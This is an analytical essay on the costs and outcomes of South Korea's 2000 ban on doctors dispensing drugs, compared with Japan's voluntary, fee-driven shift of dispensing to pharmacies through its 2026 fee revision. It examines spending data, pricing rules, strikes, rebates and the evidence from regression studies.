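The insurer's other spending was growing too. The percentages imply that its total spending rose from about 17.8 trillion won in 2001 to 28.6 trillion in 2006. If drugs had kept their 2001 share, they would have cost 6.7 trillion won in 2006. So about 2.5 trillion of the 4.2 trillion won increase in drug spending matched the growth in total spending, and the other 1.7 trillion needs an explanation specific to drugs.

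The insurer's bill had also jumped between 1999 and 2001. Jeong (2005), in *Health care reform and change in public–private mix of financing*, estimated who paid for drugs in those two years, whether a doctor or a pharmacist sold them:

| Spending on drugs (trillion won) | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 1.47 | 3.76 |
| Other public money | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Patients' own money | 3.24 | 3.41 |
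| Total | 4.93 | 7.57 |

Insurance spending on drugs grew 2.6 times, while the country's total drug spending grew by about half. Part of the insurer's increase came from paying for drugs that people used to buy from a pharmacist without a prescription. That shift alone would have reduced patients' own spending, but it rose slightly. Jeong took the patients' figures from household surveys, so they are rougher than the insurer's.

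Kim and Ruger also cite an estimate that drugs made up about 31 per cent of health spending before the reform, which would mean the share later fell. In Jeong's accounts, the share rose from 22 per cent in 1999 to 25 per cent in 2001. These figures are more believable because Jeong used the same method for both years.

### More expensive drugs or longer prescriptions?

Kim and Ruger attribute the increase to prices. They report that the number of drugs per case fell from 6.09 in 1999 to 5.80 in 2001, while the cost of drugs per episode rose from 1,170 won to 1,308 won. Dividing the cost by the number of drugs gives 192 won per drug before the ban and 226 won after it, a rise of 17 per cent.

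That calculation works only if "case" and "episode" mean the same thing, and 1,308 won is far too low for a whole episode of illness. By Jeong's count, Koreans averaged 10.6 doctor visits in 2001, or about 500 million in a population of 47 million. At 1,308 won a visit, the drugs would have cost 0.65 trillion won, less than a sixth of what the insurer spent. The figure is more likely the cost of one day's medicine.

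If so, the length of prescriptions matters as well. The government institute's first review, discussed in the previous section, implies that the medicine supplied per claim rose from 6.6 days to 8.1. Assuming that patients took every drug on the claim every day, the change breaks down like this:

| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs per claim | 6.09 | 5.80 | −5% |
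| Cost of one drug for one day (won) | 192 | 226 | +17% |
| Days of medicine per claim | 6.6 | 8.1 | +23% |
| Drug cost per claim (won) | 7,700 | 10,600 | +38% |

On this reading, longer prescriptions raised spending more than more expensive drugs did. The 17 per cent is therefore a rough estimate of the price effect, and it covers only the first year of a rise that continued until at least 2006.

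### A price rule that gave nobody a reason to bargain

From 15 November 1999, the insurer reimbursed each clinic, hospital or pharmacy for what it had actually paid for a drug, up to a ceiling. If a clinic bought a drug for 80 instead of 100, it was reimbursed 80 instead of 100. The rule was meant to end the drug margin, but buyers also gained nothing by asking for a lower price.

The government set the ceiling at the average price buyers had paid in the previous period, so if every buyer paid the ceiling, it stayed the same. Chung and Kim report that the average price soon stood at 99.2 per cent of the average ceiling. The insurer saved money at first because reimbursement prices fell by an average of 31 per cent between 1999 and 2000, according to Kim and Ruger. After that, competition between sellers did little to lower reimbursement prices.

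For more than two years, officials had said they would adopt a different method, paying all buyers according to the average transaction price. If the average is 85, a clinic that buys at 80 keeps 5, and one that buys at 90 loses 5. Every buyer then tries to beat the average, which lowers the next period's average and gradually shrinks the margin. The drawbacks were that some margin would always remain and that nearly all distributors would have to report their prices.

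Drug companies lobbied for the individual rule. Domestic firms worked through their manufacturers' association. Multinational firms set up their own association in March 1999 and hired a former senior health official as its vice president. Civic groups had campaigned to abolish the margin, and the companies persuaded them that the individual rule would abolish it. The government then chose that rule in a closed meeting, without further public discussion.

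The multinationals also won a new way to price innovative drugs. In August 1999 the government asked a task force of eight people, five of them from drug companies, to choose the method. It voted six to two to use the average factory price in seven rich countries, plus the wholesaler's margin and tax. Chung and Kim's account is detailed but not neutral, since Chung had worked on both methods the government rejected.

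The individual rule was a poor fit for the ban. While doctors sold drugs, there was a good case for taking away their margin. But from July 2000, pharmacies bought most drugs for outpatients, and they did not decide what to prescribe. Letting an independent pharmacy keep part of a discount would have rewarded it for bargaining without giving the doctor any reason to prescribe more.

The government partly accepted this view. From July 2014 it paid clinics, hospitals and pharmacies 10 to 30 per cent of what they saved by buying drugs below the ceiling price, according to *The Effects of Cost Containment and Price Policies on Pharmaceutical Expenditure*, a study of 12,904 clinics. Cutting prices directly worked better, at least for a while. In April 2012 officials lowered the prices of 6,506 drugs, almost half of those on the insurance list, by an average of 21 per cent. Drug spending per prescription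 for colds and similar infections fell by 12.9 per cent, from 7,429 won to 6,465, but spending averaged 8,069 won per prescription from mid-2014 to 2017.

### Why doctors chose more expensive products

Before the reform, doctors who dispensed drugs often earned more from a cheap generic than from a famous brand. Afterward, they officially earned nothing from either, and the choice depended on the doctor's opinion of the drugs, the patient's wishes and the companies' marketing. Patients could now read their prescriptions, and Chung and Kim write that many asked for the newer drugs that large hospitals used.

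Kim and Ruger report that the share of outpatient prescriptions for high-priced drugs rose from 26.0 per cent in March 2000 to 34.4 per cent in March 2001 at clinics, and from 59.4 to 73.2 per cent at large hospitals. They also report a much steeper rise in the use of expensive brands, from 26 per cent of patients in May 2000 to 54 per cent a year later. These last two figures may be a mix-up, because 26 per cent matches the starting figure for clinics and 54 per cent matches a later figure for the whole market.

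The whole-market figures also suggest that famous brands played a smaller part than people claim. According to the agency that reviews insurance claims, the share of high-priced drugs rose from 36.2 to 54.3 per cent after the reform, but the share of original brand-name drugs rose only from 11.4 to 14.8 per cent. Much of the shift must therefore have been to expensive drugs other than original brands, and these were often Korean products.

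Foreign companies' market share rose from 9.6 per cent in 1999 to 22.7 per cent in 2000, with most of the gain coming from small and mid-sized Korean firms. But doctors could still dispense for the first half of 2000, so the ban can hardly explain the whole increase. The price rule, which had already removed the official margin on generics by then, probably contributed.

### How the strikes led to higher fees

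The price rule and the ban together threatened income that the government had long let doctors earn to make up for inadequate fees. About 40,000 doctors demonstrated in February 2000. Doctors went on strike for several days at a time in April, June, August and October, and more than 90 per cent of clinics joined the June strike. Interns and residents, who did much of the work in teaching hospitals, stayed on strike for over four months.

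Doctors also had concerns besides money. Lee (2004), in *What Drove Korean Doctors into the Streets?*, gives a doctor's view of the dispute. Doctors suspected that pharmacists would go on diagnosing patients despite the law. They also feared losing some of their patients' trust if they no longer handed over the medicine, which in traditional Korean practice more or less was the treatment. Lee also complains that officials attacked doctors for income the government had tacitly allowed.

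The government exempted injections and raised fees, but accounts of the size of the increase vary:

- Chung and Kim say that it raised doctors' fees on five occasions, by 44 per cent in total.
- Jeong puts the total at 41 per cent.
- Kim and Ruger report a 72 per cent rise in the consultation fee for outpatients and a fivefold rise in the prescribing fee.

These three figures can all be roughly right, because the first two cover fees as a whole and the third covers individual fees. Imagine a clinic that earns 100 in fees, with 50 from consultations, 2 from prescribing and 48 from everything else. If consultation fees rise by 72 per cent and prescribing fees rise fivefold, the clinic earns 36 more from consultations and 8 more from prescribing. Its total rises by 44 per cent to 144, although its income from everything else is unchanged. The real proportions are unknown. The fivefold figure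 is also the least certain of the three, since Kim and Ruger elsewhere mention a rise of 69 per cent in "prescription charges".

The insurer needed money quickly and raised premiums by 9 per cent in 2000, but its payments grew by 32.2 per cent in 2001, which left it with a record deficit. Lee writes that the government later held down fees again to repair the insurer's finances.

Fees are separate from drug spending, though critics of the reform often add the two together. Raising the consultation fee increases the insurer's total spending, which by itself would lower the share spent on drugs. The settlement therefore helps to explain the deficit, as similar compensation did on a smaller scale in Taiwan, but it cannot explain why drugs took a growing share of the budget.

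### What clinics and pharmacies earned

The same is true of the fees that pharmacies received for dispensing. *Re-evaluation by the Korean Government is urgent*, an article by Yoon in the Korean Medical Association's journal, gives a total of 18.4 trillion won between 2000 and 2009, or nearly 2 trillion a year. Some of this replaced money that doctors had earned for the same work. Kim and Ruger note that doctors had formerly covered the cost of dispensing out of their margin.

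Both professions came out ahead. In a Korean-language study, 정 (2004), in *Impact of Korea's reform for separation between prescribing and dispensing of drugs*, compared their accounts for 1998 and 2001:

| Average per business (million won a year) | Clinic | Pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Income, 1998 | 299 | 60 |
| Income, 2001 | 338 | 305 |
| Extra profit due to the reform | 50–83 | 23–87 |

A pharmacy's income grew fivefold mainly because it now included the price of drugs that patients used to get from their doctor, and most of this money went to suppliers. Clinics no longer had to buy these drugs, so their profit could rise by more than their income. Estimates of clinics' profit vary widely, but even the lowest suggests that the fee settlement more than replaced what the average clinic lost.

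Hospitals did worse than clinics. Kim and Ruger report that fees for insured services rose by up to 33 per cent at clinics but fell by 2 per cent at general hospitals and 4 per cent at the largest ones. Many hospital doctors left to open clinics.

### Did hospitals sell more uninsured services?

The government does not regulate what hospitals charge for services that insurance does not cover. Kim and Ruger argue that hospitals used these services to make up for their lost drug income. After the reform, the services' share of profit rose from 19 to 26 per cent in general hospitals and from 21 to 30 per cent in smaller hospitals.

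Uninsured services can make up a larger share of a hospital's profit without any extra sales. If a hospital earns 19 of its 100 in profit from uninsured services and then loses 27 in drug profit, the same 19 becomes 26 per cent of the remaining 73. Hospitals had just lost a large source of profit, so some of the increase in share must have happened this way.

Jeong's accounts also show little sign of a surge. Patients' out-of-pocket payments to hospitals fell from 4.40 trillion won in 1999 to 3.33 trillion in 2001. Part of this fall came from outpatient drugs, which patients now paid for at a pharmacy. But out-of-pocket payments for inpatient care, which the ban did not affect, also fell, from 2.29 trillion won to 1.69 trillion. Hospitals may well have pushed uninsured services harder, but the evidence is weak, and these services would not appear in the insurer's drug spending anyway.

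### How drug companies went on paying doctors

After the ban, doctors still chose the product, but pharmacies bought it and the insurer paid close to the ceiling price. A company that could make a drug for 40 and sell it for 100 had plenty of money to reward the doctors who chose it. Before the reform, it could reward them with a discount, but once pharmacies were the buyers, it had to give doctors a rebate instead.

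The reform largely separated prescribing from dispensing, but doctors could still gain from the drugs they prescribed. Kim and Ruger write that foreign companies gave doctors sizable non-cash benefits. Discounts also continued. A government-funded study cited by Chung and Kim found that companies sold drugs to wholesalers at 5 to 85 per cent below the price ceiling. The wholesalers then allegedly issued documents showing that hospitals and pharmacies had paid the full price, and either kept the difference or secretly returned part of it to the buyer.

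At first the law mainly targeted the companies that paid rebates. Amendments in November 2010 also made it a crime for a doctor or pharmacist to accept one. Doctors now have a stronger reason to refuse, but neither side can report a deal without admitting to a crime. The payments have not stopped. In 2023 the Korea Fair Trade Commission fined JW Pharmaceutical almost 30 billion won for giving benefits to about 1,500 hospitals and clinics to promote its drugs.

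### Should the pharmacist choose the brand?

Pharmacists want to remove the reason for these rebates by having doctors prescribe an ingredient and letting pharmacists choose the product. Doctors may already prescribe by ingredient or product name. In September 2025 a parliamentary committee approved a change that would let pharmacists who substitute an equivalent product notify the insurance review agency instead of the doctor, as Lee (2025) reported in *Generic dispensing, collusion ban pass legislative committee*.

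Bizhankook's *National Assembly's Push for 'Generic Prescription' Bill Re-ignites 26-Year-Old Conflict* describes two bills from the ruling Democratic Party that would go further. Jang Jong-tae's bill would require doctors to prescribe by ingredient when a drug is officially in unstable supply. Doctors who refused would face up to a year in prison or a fine of 10 million won. Kim Yoon's bill would let the health minister recommend prescribing by ingredient for these drugs and for essential medicines. Kim is a doctor, and the trade newspaper Dailypharm lists another former doctor among the lawmakers who held a forum on the subject with the pharmacists' association.

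About 200 doctors protested outside parliament on 11 March 2026. They argued that products with the same ingredient can act differently, and that doctors would be responsible for drugs that pharmacists had chosen. A patient group at the rally warned that the effect could be anywhere from 20 per cent weaker to 25 per cent stronger.

The doctors' claim misreads the test. Korea's regulator compares a generic with the original and calculates a range that probably contains the true ratio between them. The whole range has to lie between 80 and 125 per cent. A generic that delivered 18 per cent less of the drug on average would almost certainly fail, because part of its range would fall below 80. The doctors have a better point about patients who switch repeatedly between generics, because the test compares each generic only with the original, and small differences in dose matter for a few drugs.

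The pharmacists reply that doctors prescribe these same generics every day. With dozens of products for one ingredient, they say, companies compete for doctors' favour instead of on price. Their association claims that full ingredient prescribing, with pharmacists dispensing the cheapest or a mid-priced version, would save 7.9 trillion won a year. This looks very optimistic, since it is nearly half of the US$14.9 billion (about 17 trillion won) the country spent on drugs in 2018. Spending has grown since then, but many drugs have no generic. The two bills would save only a small part of that amount because they cover only limited groups of drugs.

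Companies would also have a reason to court pharmacists instead of doctors. Pharmacies were among the buyers in the false-invoice schemes that Chung and Kim describe, and a pharmacist who picks the product and keeps a hidden discount is in much the same position as the old dispensing doctor. Unlike the doctor, however, the pharmacist could not profit by adding another drug to the prescription. Ingredient prescribing would lower spending only if the rules also required pharmacists to choose the cheaper product or made it more profitable to dispense.

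Doctors have threatened to boycott the separation system and prescribe only original drugs if parliament passes a bill requiring them to prescribe by generic name (INN), as Kang (2026) reported in *Doctors "If INN prescribing is enforced, will boycott the SPD"*. Prescribing only original drugs would raise drug spending considerably.

The bills have stalled. The health subcommittee ran out of time for them in March. In April the parties agreed to leave disputed bills off the agenda, although the government had made the INN prescribing bill a national priority (Lee, 2026, *INN Prescribing Bill may be excluded from April subcommittee*). In July the parties were still arguing over who would chair the committee (Lee, 2026, *Healthcare bills should put patients first*). There has been no sign of a vote since. In late October, 이 (2026, *처방전 받을 때 약값 30~50% 낮추는 '동일성분 조제' 요청법*) was still advising patients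 to ask for a product with the same ingredient themselves, which the article says can make a drug 30 to 50 per cent cheaper.

### Did the reform fail?

Kim, Chung and Lee (2004), in *Lessons from Korea's pharmaceutical policy reform*, doubt that the country gained enough to justify the loss of convenience, worse access to care, higher drug spending and larger deficit. Yoon goes further, saying that the reform met none of its aims, and cites a 2008 survey in which 87 per cent of people would have preferred to get their medicine where they saw the doctor. The first article shares two authors with Chung and Kim's, and Yoon's appeared in the journal of the association that led the strikes, so these are not independent assessments.

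Defenders point out that separation also had medical purposes, such as having a pharmacist check prescriptions. Jeong adds that the reform brought more drugs under public insurance, which raised the public share of drug spending from 34 to 55 per cent. Part of the insurer's higher bill therefore benefited patients who used to pay pharmacists the full price of drugs such as antibiotics.

The government had also promised lower health spending, so the claim that the reform was never about cost is not quite accurate. The critics are right that the reform failed to meet that objective, since no saving appeared in the insurer's accounts.

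They are less convincing when they blame the ban for the whole increase. The government could have banned dispensing by doctors and still rewarded pharmacies for buying cheaply. Kwon (2003), in *Pharmaceutical reform and physician strikes in Korea*, attributes much of the high cost to poor planning and to the government's failure to win over the public, which weakened its position when the doctors went on strike. Drug spending still grew by 16 per cent in 2006, long after the fee settlement and the first switch to expensive products. Ageing, chronic illness and new medicines would have pushed it up under any system. There was no region outside the reform to compare, so nobody can say how much lower or higher spending would have been if doctors had gone on selling drugs.

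The value of the pharmacist's check is even less certain. Neither side has shown how many dangerous prescriptions pharmacists caught after 2000.

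## How did Japan move dispensing to pharmacies without a ban?

Japan first tried to separate prescribing from dispensing by law. The Diet passed Law No. 244 in June 1951, almost half a century before South Korea's ban. Japan was still under Allied occupation, and a mission from the American Pharmaceutical Association had visited two years earlier. The law took effect in April 1956, according to PMDA, Japan's drug regulator. Its final form let doctors keep dispensing to any patient who asked, and most patients had always got their medicine from their doctors. Iizuka attributes the law's failure to strong opposition from the doctors' association.

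In October 1971 the Japan Pharmaceutical Association, which represents pharmacists, stopped demanding compulsory separation and accepted that each doctor would choose whether to leave dispensing to pharmacies. From then on the government paid doctors to do so. In 1974 it raised the fee from 100 yen to 500 yen for writing a prescription that a pharmacy would fill. Pharmacists call 1974 the first year of separation, but the number of these prescriptions grew markedly only in the 1990s, as Yazawa (2013) points out in *院外処方の評価に関する研究*, a study for the doctors' association.

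### Why doctors eventually gave up dispensing

The NLI Research Institute (ニッセイ基礎研究所, 2015) gives two reasons for the change. The government paid doctors more for an outside prescription than for one they filled themselves, and it repeatedly cut reimbursement prices, which reduced the drug margin. A doctor gains by giving up dispensing when

outside fee − in-house fee > drug margin − cost of dispensing

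Suppose the outside fee is 300 yen higher, an average patient's drugs have a reimbursement price of 3,000 yen, and storing and handing them out costs the clinic 150 yen. At a margin of 20 per cent, the clinic earns 600 − 150 = 450 yen by dispensing, so the doctor keeps dispensing. At a margin of 10 per cent, it earns only 150 yen, so the doctor does better to take the 300 yen and close the dispensary.

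Much of the fall in the margin came from the government cutting the allowance in the price formula from 15 per cent in 1992 to 2 per cent in 2000. At 2 per cent, a drug that costs clinics 80 eventually earns them less than 2, instead of the 14 in the earlier example.

The timing suggests that the shrinking margin mattered more than the fee. According to the health ministry's 2007 white paper, pharmacies filled only 135 million outside prescriptions in fiscal 1989, fifteen years after the fee rise. The number then grew from 179 million in fiscal 1992 to 560 million in fiscal 2001. But it had already begun to rise before the new price formula, and the higher fee still rewarded doctors who switched. Ishikawa also writes in *医薬分業による医薬品流通の変化* that separation advanced as the margin fell.

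### From one prescription in five to four in five

Doctors still dispensed about 80 per cent of drugs in 1995. Pharmacies filled 44.5 per cent of prescriptions by 2001, according to Hayase (2003) in *医薬分業の問題点*, and about 65 per cent by fiscal 2011, according to Yazawa. The Japan Pharmaceutical Association's (日本薬剤師会) latest figure is 82.2 per cent for fiscal 2025, up from 82.1 per cent the year before. Japan has therefore moved about four fifths of outpatient prescriptions to pharmacies without a ban, but it took fifty years and the share has almost stopped growing.

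The regions still differ. Pharmacies fill 94.0 per cent of prescriptions in Akita, in the north, and 66.6 per cent in Wakayama, south of Osaka.

These percentages are estimates, because nobody counts the prescriptions that doctors fill themselves. The association estimates the total number of prescriptions by assuming that 66.9 per cent of medical visits and 8.6 per cent of dental visits lead to one in every prefecture. It then divides the number that pharmacies filled by this total. If two prefectures each had 1,000 medical visits and pharmacies in each filled 500 prescriptions, both would get a rate of 75 per cent (500 ÷ 669). But if doctors actually prescribed at 600 visits in one and 740 in the other, the true rates would be 83 and 68 per cent.

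### Gate pharmacies

Many of these prescriptions went to what people in Japan call gate pharmacies, which opened directly in front of hospitals and clinics. Iizuka writes that the prescribing doctor often owned such a pharmacy or received rebates from it. The government made these financial links illegal in 1996, but they seem to have continued for at least a while.

Today a pharmacy in the insurance system may not share its structure or management with a clinic. A doctor may not steer patients to a particular pharmacy, and a pharmacy may not pay a doctor or anyone else for sending it patients. These rules address the separation of income, but they don't address pharmacies that are legally independent yet would have to close if the clinic across the street stopped sending them patients.

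In 2015 the health ministry published a plan to move patients from gate pharmacies to "family" pharmacies, which would track everything a patient takes. Every pharmacy was supposed to work this way by 2025 and to have moved away from the hospital gate by 2035. In *令和８年度診療報酬改定の概要* (2026), an outline of the latest fee revision, the ministry admits that the plan is nowhere near its goal. The share of pharmacies that get at least 85 per cent of their prescriptions from one clinic or hospital rose from 32.5 per cent in 2015 to 39.3 per cent in 2024. The 2015 figure covers 45,147 pharmacies and the 2024 figure 60,086, so some of the rise may come from better coverage, but the data show no sign of the decline the ministry wanted.

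Patients have good reasons to use a gate pharmacy. It is close, and it is likely to stock what the doctor across the street prescribes.

### How the 2026 revision treats them

The government's main tool is the basic fee, which a pharmacy receives for each prescription on top of the price of the drugs. The fee is lower for many pharmacies that depend on one clinic or hospital. From June 2026 the amounts are:

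| Pharmacy | Basic fee per prescription (yen) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pharmacy | 470 |
| Over 1,800 prescriptions a month, more than 85% from one source | 300 |
| Mid-sized chain, more than 85% from one source | 250 |
| Largest chains, more than 85% from one source | 200 |
| Largest chains, 85% or less from one source | 370 |
| Property deal or other special tie with the clinic or hospital that supplies over half of its prescriptions | 50 |

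The pharmacists' association's *調剤報酬点数表（令和8年6月1日施行）* (2026), a table of the new fees, shows that pharmacies in the last row also lose most of their other fees. Chain pharmacies that have a lease with a clinic or hospital get the lower chain rates even if they do not depend on that clinic or hospital for prescriptions.

The revision also takes 150 yen off the basic fee of some new pharmacies that get more than 85 per cent of their prescriptions from one source. The cut applies in big cities where pharmacies already cluster near a hospital or each other, and in medical malls, which are buildings or sites with several clinics. For this purpose the ministry now counts all the clinics in a mall as one source, so a pharmacy can no longer appear independent by taking prescriptions from several clinics in the same mall. Toyo Keizai (2026), in *曲がり角の｢医療モール内薬局｣*, reports that the change is forcing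 pharmacies that rely on location to rethink their business.

For most existing gate pharmacies, though, the new rules change little. Pharmacies open before June 2026 are exempt from the 150-yen cut for now. About 79 per cent of all pharmacies handled fewer than 1,800 prescriptions a month in March 2026, so a typical gate pharmacy outside a chain still gets the full 470 yen per prescription. Suppose a competitor opens beside such a pharmacy in a crowded part of Tokyo, also depends on one clinic, and each of them fills 1,000 prescriptions a month. The competitor gets 300 − 150 = 150 yen per prescription, or 320,000 yen a month less than the existing pharmacy. The cut may stop more gate pharmacies from opening, but it also protects the existing ones from competition.

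Lower fees also encourage patients to use the pharmacies that the ministry wants them to leave. A patient who pays 30 per cent of the bill saves 51 yen by going to a pharmacy with a basic fee of 300 yen instead of 470, though this is too little to matter much.

The ministry is also trying to prevent a new kind of gate pharmacy. A change in the law allows booths, including in pharmacies, where patients can see a doctor online. Patients would probably get their medicine at the same pharmacy, so the revision cuts the basic fee of a pharmacy with a booth to 50 yen, except in areas without a doctor.

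### Did drugs cost less where more doctors stopped dispensing?

Because each doctor could choose, separation spread much further in some prefectures than in others. Yokoi and Tashiro (2014), in *Influence of the Separation of Prescription and Dispensation of Medicine*, used these differences to estimate its effect on drug costs. They compared all 47 prefectures in fiscal 2011, when the separation rate ranged from 35 to 83 per cent. Their result, converted to yen at their rate of 100 to the dollar, is

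C = 360 − 0.70 S − 2.90 G + 1.16 E

where C is the cost of one day's oral medicine on a prescription, S the separation rate, G the rate at which generics replaced brand-name drugs and E the share of people aged 75 or over, all three in per cent. A prefecture with a separation rate 10 points higher had costs about 7 yen a day lower, or 2.7 per cent of the average of 261 yen. The figures imply a margin of error of roughly 3.5 yen either way. The link with age could be due to chance.

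Yokoi and Tashiro, who list a pharmacy among their affiliations, conclude that separation reduced costs as effectively as generics did, but this is true only in a limited sense. Each additional percentage point of generic use was associated with a saving of 2.90 yen, four times the saving for a point of separation. The two look equally important because separation rates varied about four times as much between prefectures as generic rates did.

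Yokoi and Tashiro then looked at whether patients got fewer drugs or cheaper ones in fiscal 2012 to 2014, in *Japanese Community Pharmacists' Dispensing Influences Medicine Price Reduction more than Prescription Numbers* (2015). Where the separation rate was 10 percentage points higher, each drug cost 1.5 to 1.9 yen less per day, or about 2 per cent. The number of drugs per prescription was also about 1 per cent lower, but that difference could be due to chance in all three years. Doctors who had prescribed for profit should have cut unnecessary drugs once they stopped selling them, so this result only weakly supports the profit explanation. The lower price could come from pharmacists dispensing more generics, but Yokoi and Tashiro say they cannot tell whether it does.

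*Prescription, Dispensation, and Generic Medicine Replacement Ratios* (2015), Yokoi and Tashiro's study of fiscal 2013, found that oral and injected medicines cost less where more doctors had given up dispensing, but external medicines, mostly pain-relief patches, did not. They suggest that patients ask for patches themselves, sometimes to stock up or to give to friends, so it makes no difference whether the doctor profits. This is plausible and fits the idea that separation affects only the demand that doctors create.

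### Why the prefectures are hard to compare

The cost data cover only prescriptions filled by pharmacies, not drugs dispensed by doctors. Yokoi and Tashiro note that large hospitals with advanced technology were usually the first to separate prescribing from dispensing. In a prefecture with a low separation rate, pharmacies would therefore mostly see hospital patients, who tend to need more expensive drugs. As local clinics join in, the average cost in the data falls even if doctors don't change what they prescribe.

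Suppose that hospitals write 40 of every 100 prescriptions in a prefecture, at 300 yen a day, and clinics write the other 60, at 200 yen. If only the hospitals use outside pharmacies, the separation rate is 40 per cent and the average cost in the data is 300 yen. If half of the clinics join them, the rate is 70 per cent and the average is

(40 × 300 + 30 × 200) ÷ 70 = 257 yen

In this invented example, the cost falls by 1.4 yen for each percentage point of separation, twice what Yokoi and Tashiro found, even though nobody has saved anything. The figures for injected medicines give some reason to take this problem seriously. In the 2013 data, a separation rate 10 points higher was associated with costs about 8 per cent lower for drugs that patients inject at home, such as insulin, growth hormone and painkillers for cancer, compared with 2.5 per cent lower for oral drugs. The profit motive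 is unlikely to have distorted the use of injected drugs three times as much as that of ordinary pills. It is more likely that hospital patients used more of them.

Prefectures may also differ in illness, wealth and doctors' habits, and the studies adjust for few of these differences. One adjustment holds the rate of generic use constant. If pharmacies save money by switching patients to generics, this adjustment leaves that saving out of the estimated effect of separation.

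Following the same doctors as they stop dispensing would be a better test. Kinoshita, Kobayashi and Fukuda tried this in 2004 with 24 hospitals and clinics but, according to Yokoi and Tashiro, could not conclude whether drugs cost more or less after the switch. An older comparison of four districts found that drug charges fell by 10 to 20 per cent in three and rose in the fourth by either 20 or 30 per cent (Yokoi and Tashiro give both figures). On this evidence, separation may have made drugs somewhat cheaper in Japan, but nobody has shown it convincingly.

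### Why do pharmacies' patients get more drugs?

A health ministry (厚生労働省) survey of insurance claims reviewed in August 2025 seems to show the opposite of what reformers expected:

| | Doctor dispensed | Pharmacy dispensed |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs per claim | 3.19 | 3.71 |
| Drugs per claim, insurance for people aged 75 and over | 3.81 | 4.50 |
| Drugs per claim, other patients | 2.90 | 3.35 |
| Claims with drugs worth less than 5,000 yen | 76.8% | 68.5% |
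| Claims with drugs worth 20,000 yen or more | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Generics as a share of drugs that have a generic version | 75.8% | 88.6% |

Patients who got their medicine from the doctor received fewer drugs than those who used a pharmacy, and their drugs cost less. Age cannot explain the difference, because it appears both among patients on older people's insurance and among other patients. Judging by the averages, older people's insurance also accounted for similar shares of claims, at about 32 per cent of the doctors' and 31 per cent of the pharmacies'.

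Illness is a more likely explanation. Hospitals send most outpatients to pharmacies, and people with several diseases or a rare one tend to go to hospitals. A clinic that dispenses probably keeps a limited stock and suits patients who need a few common drugs. Comparing patients of the same age does not account for these differences in illness. However, cancer drugs make up a larger share of drug costs for patients who get their drugs from doctors (25.7 per cent) than for those who use pharmacies (11.2 per cent). The higher figure includes drugs injected at the clinic or hospital, so it is weak evidence about which group gets the more expensive pills.

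The two columns also differ slightly in what they cover. The comparison of drug costs includes everything on a pharmacy's claim but only the drugs listed under "medication" on a doctor's claim, so it leaves out drugs that doctors claim under other headings, such as home care.

Illness may not explain the whole difference. Among children under 15, who are rarely seriously ill, 60.5 per cent of the doctors' claims were for only one or two drugs, compared with 41.5 per cent of the pharmacies'. Different specialties may account for this, or doctors may prescribe more freely when they do not have to keep the drugs in stock. The survey cannot settle the question, because that would require comparing patients with the same illness and severity.

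The difference in generics probably has more to do with pharmacies. Since 2008 the government has paid them extra for dispensing generics, and pharmacists can usually substitute one without asking the doctor.

### The margin moved to the pharmacy

Pharmacies now earn the drug margin on most prescriptions. They can often choose which product to dispense, and generics of the same drug have up to three different prices. *Paying More at Fixed Prices* (Kakehi and Ibuka, 2026) studied what happened when this choice suddenly mattered.

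In March 2021 the government ordered Nichi-Iko, a large maker of generics, to suspend production because of faulty manufacturing. Kakehi and Ibuka compared patients who had been taking Nichi-Iko's products for high blood pressure or cholesterol with those taking the same drugs from other makers. The Nichi-Iko patients' out-of-pocket payments rose by up to 21 per cent. Pharmacies briefly gave some of them the brand-name drug, but most of the increase came from a lasting switch to more expensive generics.

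The bonus for generics did not discourage pharmacies from dispensing expensive ones, because they earned the same bonus for an expensive generic as for a cheap one. Kakehi and Ibuka estimate that paying pharmacies about 60 yen for choosing the cheaper generic would have saved a net 663 yen in total medical spending per affected prescription. The estimate is rough, and a pharmacy cannot dispense a cheap generic that is out of stock. The 2026 revision abolished the separate bonus and made a generic share of 85 per cent a condition for a different one, but pharmacies still have no reason to prefer the cheaper generic.

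### What pharmacies cost in 2025

In fiscal 2025 pharmacies' bills came to 8.72 trillion yen for 887 million prescriptions, according to the health ministry's *令和７年度 調剤医療費（電算処理分）の動向* (2026). That is 9,839 yen per prescription:

| Yen per prescription | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy services | 2,301 | 2,676 |
| Drugs | 6,533 | 7,144 |
| Medical materials | 16 | 19 |
| Total | 8,850 | 9,839 |

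Drug costs rose by 611 yen, of which injected drugs account for 554 yen, so new and expensive treatments explain most of the increase. Service costs grew faster, by 16 per cent compared with 9 per cent for drugs. Of the 2,676 yen for services in 2025, 1,241 yen paid for advising patients and managing their medicines, 927 yen for the basic fee and its bonuses, and 444 yen for preparing the drugs. Small supplements made up the rest.

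Not all of the 2,676 yen is an extra cost of separation, since clinics that dispense also get fees for the work. But even on the most generous reading of Yokoi and Tashiro's results, savings on medicines would barely cover the extra cost. In their 2013 data, each percentage point of separation was associated with a saving of 0.765 yen a day on all medicines. If that link were entirely causal and held from no separation to complete separation, the saving would be about 77 yen a day, or 2,300 yen on a 30-day prescription and 540 yen on a 7-day one.

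### Do patients get value for the money?

Yazawa argues that pharmacies may have become too profitable. When doctors sent out few prescriptions, a pharmacy needed a high fee for each one to survive. Pharmacies now fill many more, and chains have grown, so the cost of filling each prescription should have fallen. Her institute belongs to the doctors' association, which has an obvious interest in the matter, but prescription volumes support part of her argument. The average pharmacy filled about 310 prescriptions a month in fiscal 1989 and 1,276 in March 2026. This does not prove the fees are too high, because the government now expects pharmacists to do more for each patient, and many pharmacies are much smaller than average.

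The health ministry defends separation mainly on medical grounds. Patients can see what they are taking, doctors can prescribe drugs they do not stock, and hospital pharmacists have more time for inpatients. Above all, a family pharmacy can check for duplicate prescriptions and dangerous combinations when a patient sees several doctors.

Gate pharmacies weaken this last argument, which is the best one. A patient who visits three clinics and uses the pharmacy next to each has three pharmacists, none of whom dispenses all the drugs. A medicine notebook or shared electronic records can show each pharmacist the full list, but that benefit comes from the records, which a dispensing doctor could use too. Hayase wrote in 2003 that pharmacists, doctors and patients were asking whether separation was necessary or working, partly because people had not noticed its advantages.

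The government partly accepted the critics' case in its 2026 revision. Until then, a pharmacist whom the patient had chosen as a family pharmacist received 760 yen for advising on each prescription. The government abolished this fee and now pays family pharmacists the same as others for ordinary advice. They receive extra for particular tasks, such as 500 yen for following up by phone and 2,300 yen for visiting a patient at home to check on medicines. The pharmacists' association welcomed the revision in February 2026, including its payments for preventing side effects and dealing with leftover drugs.

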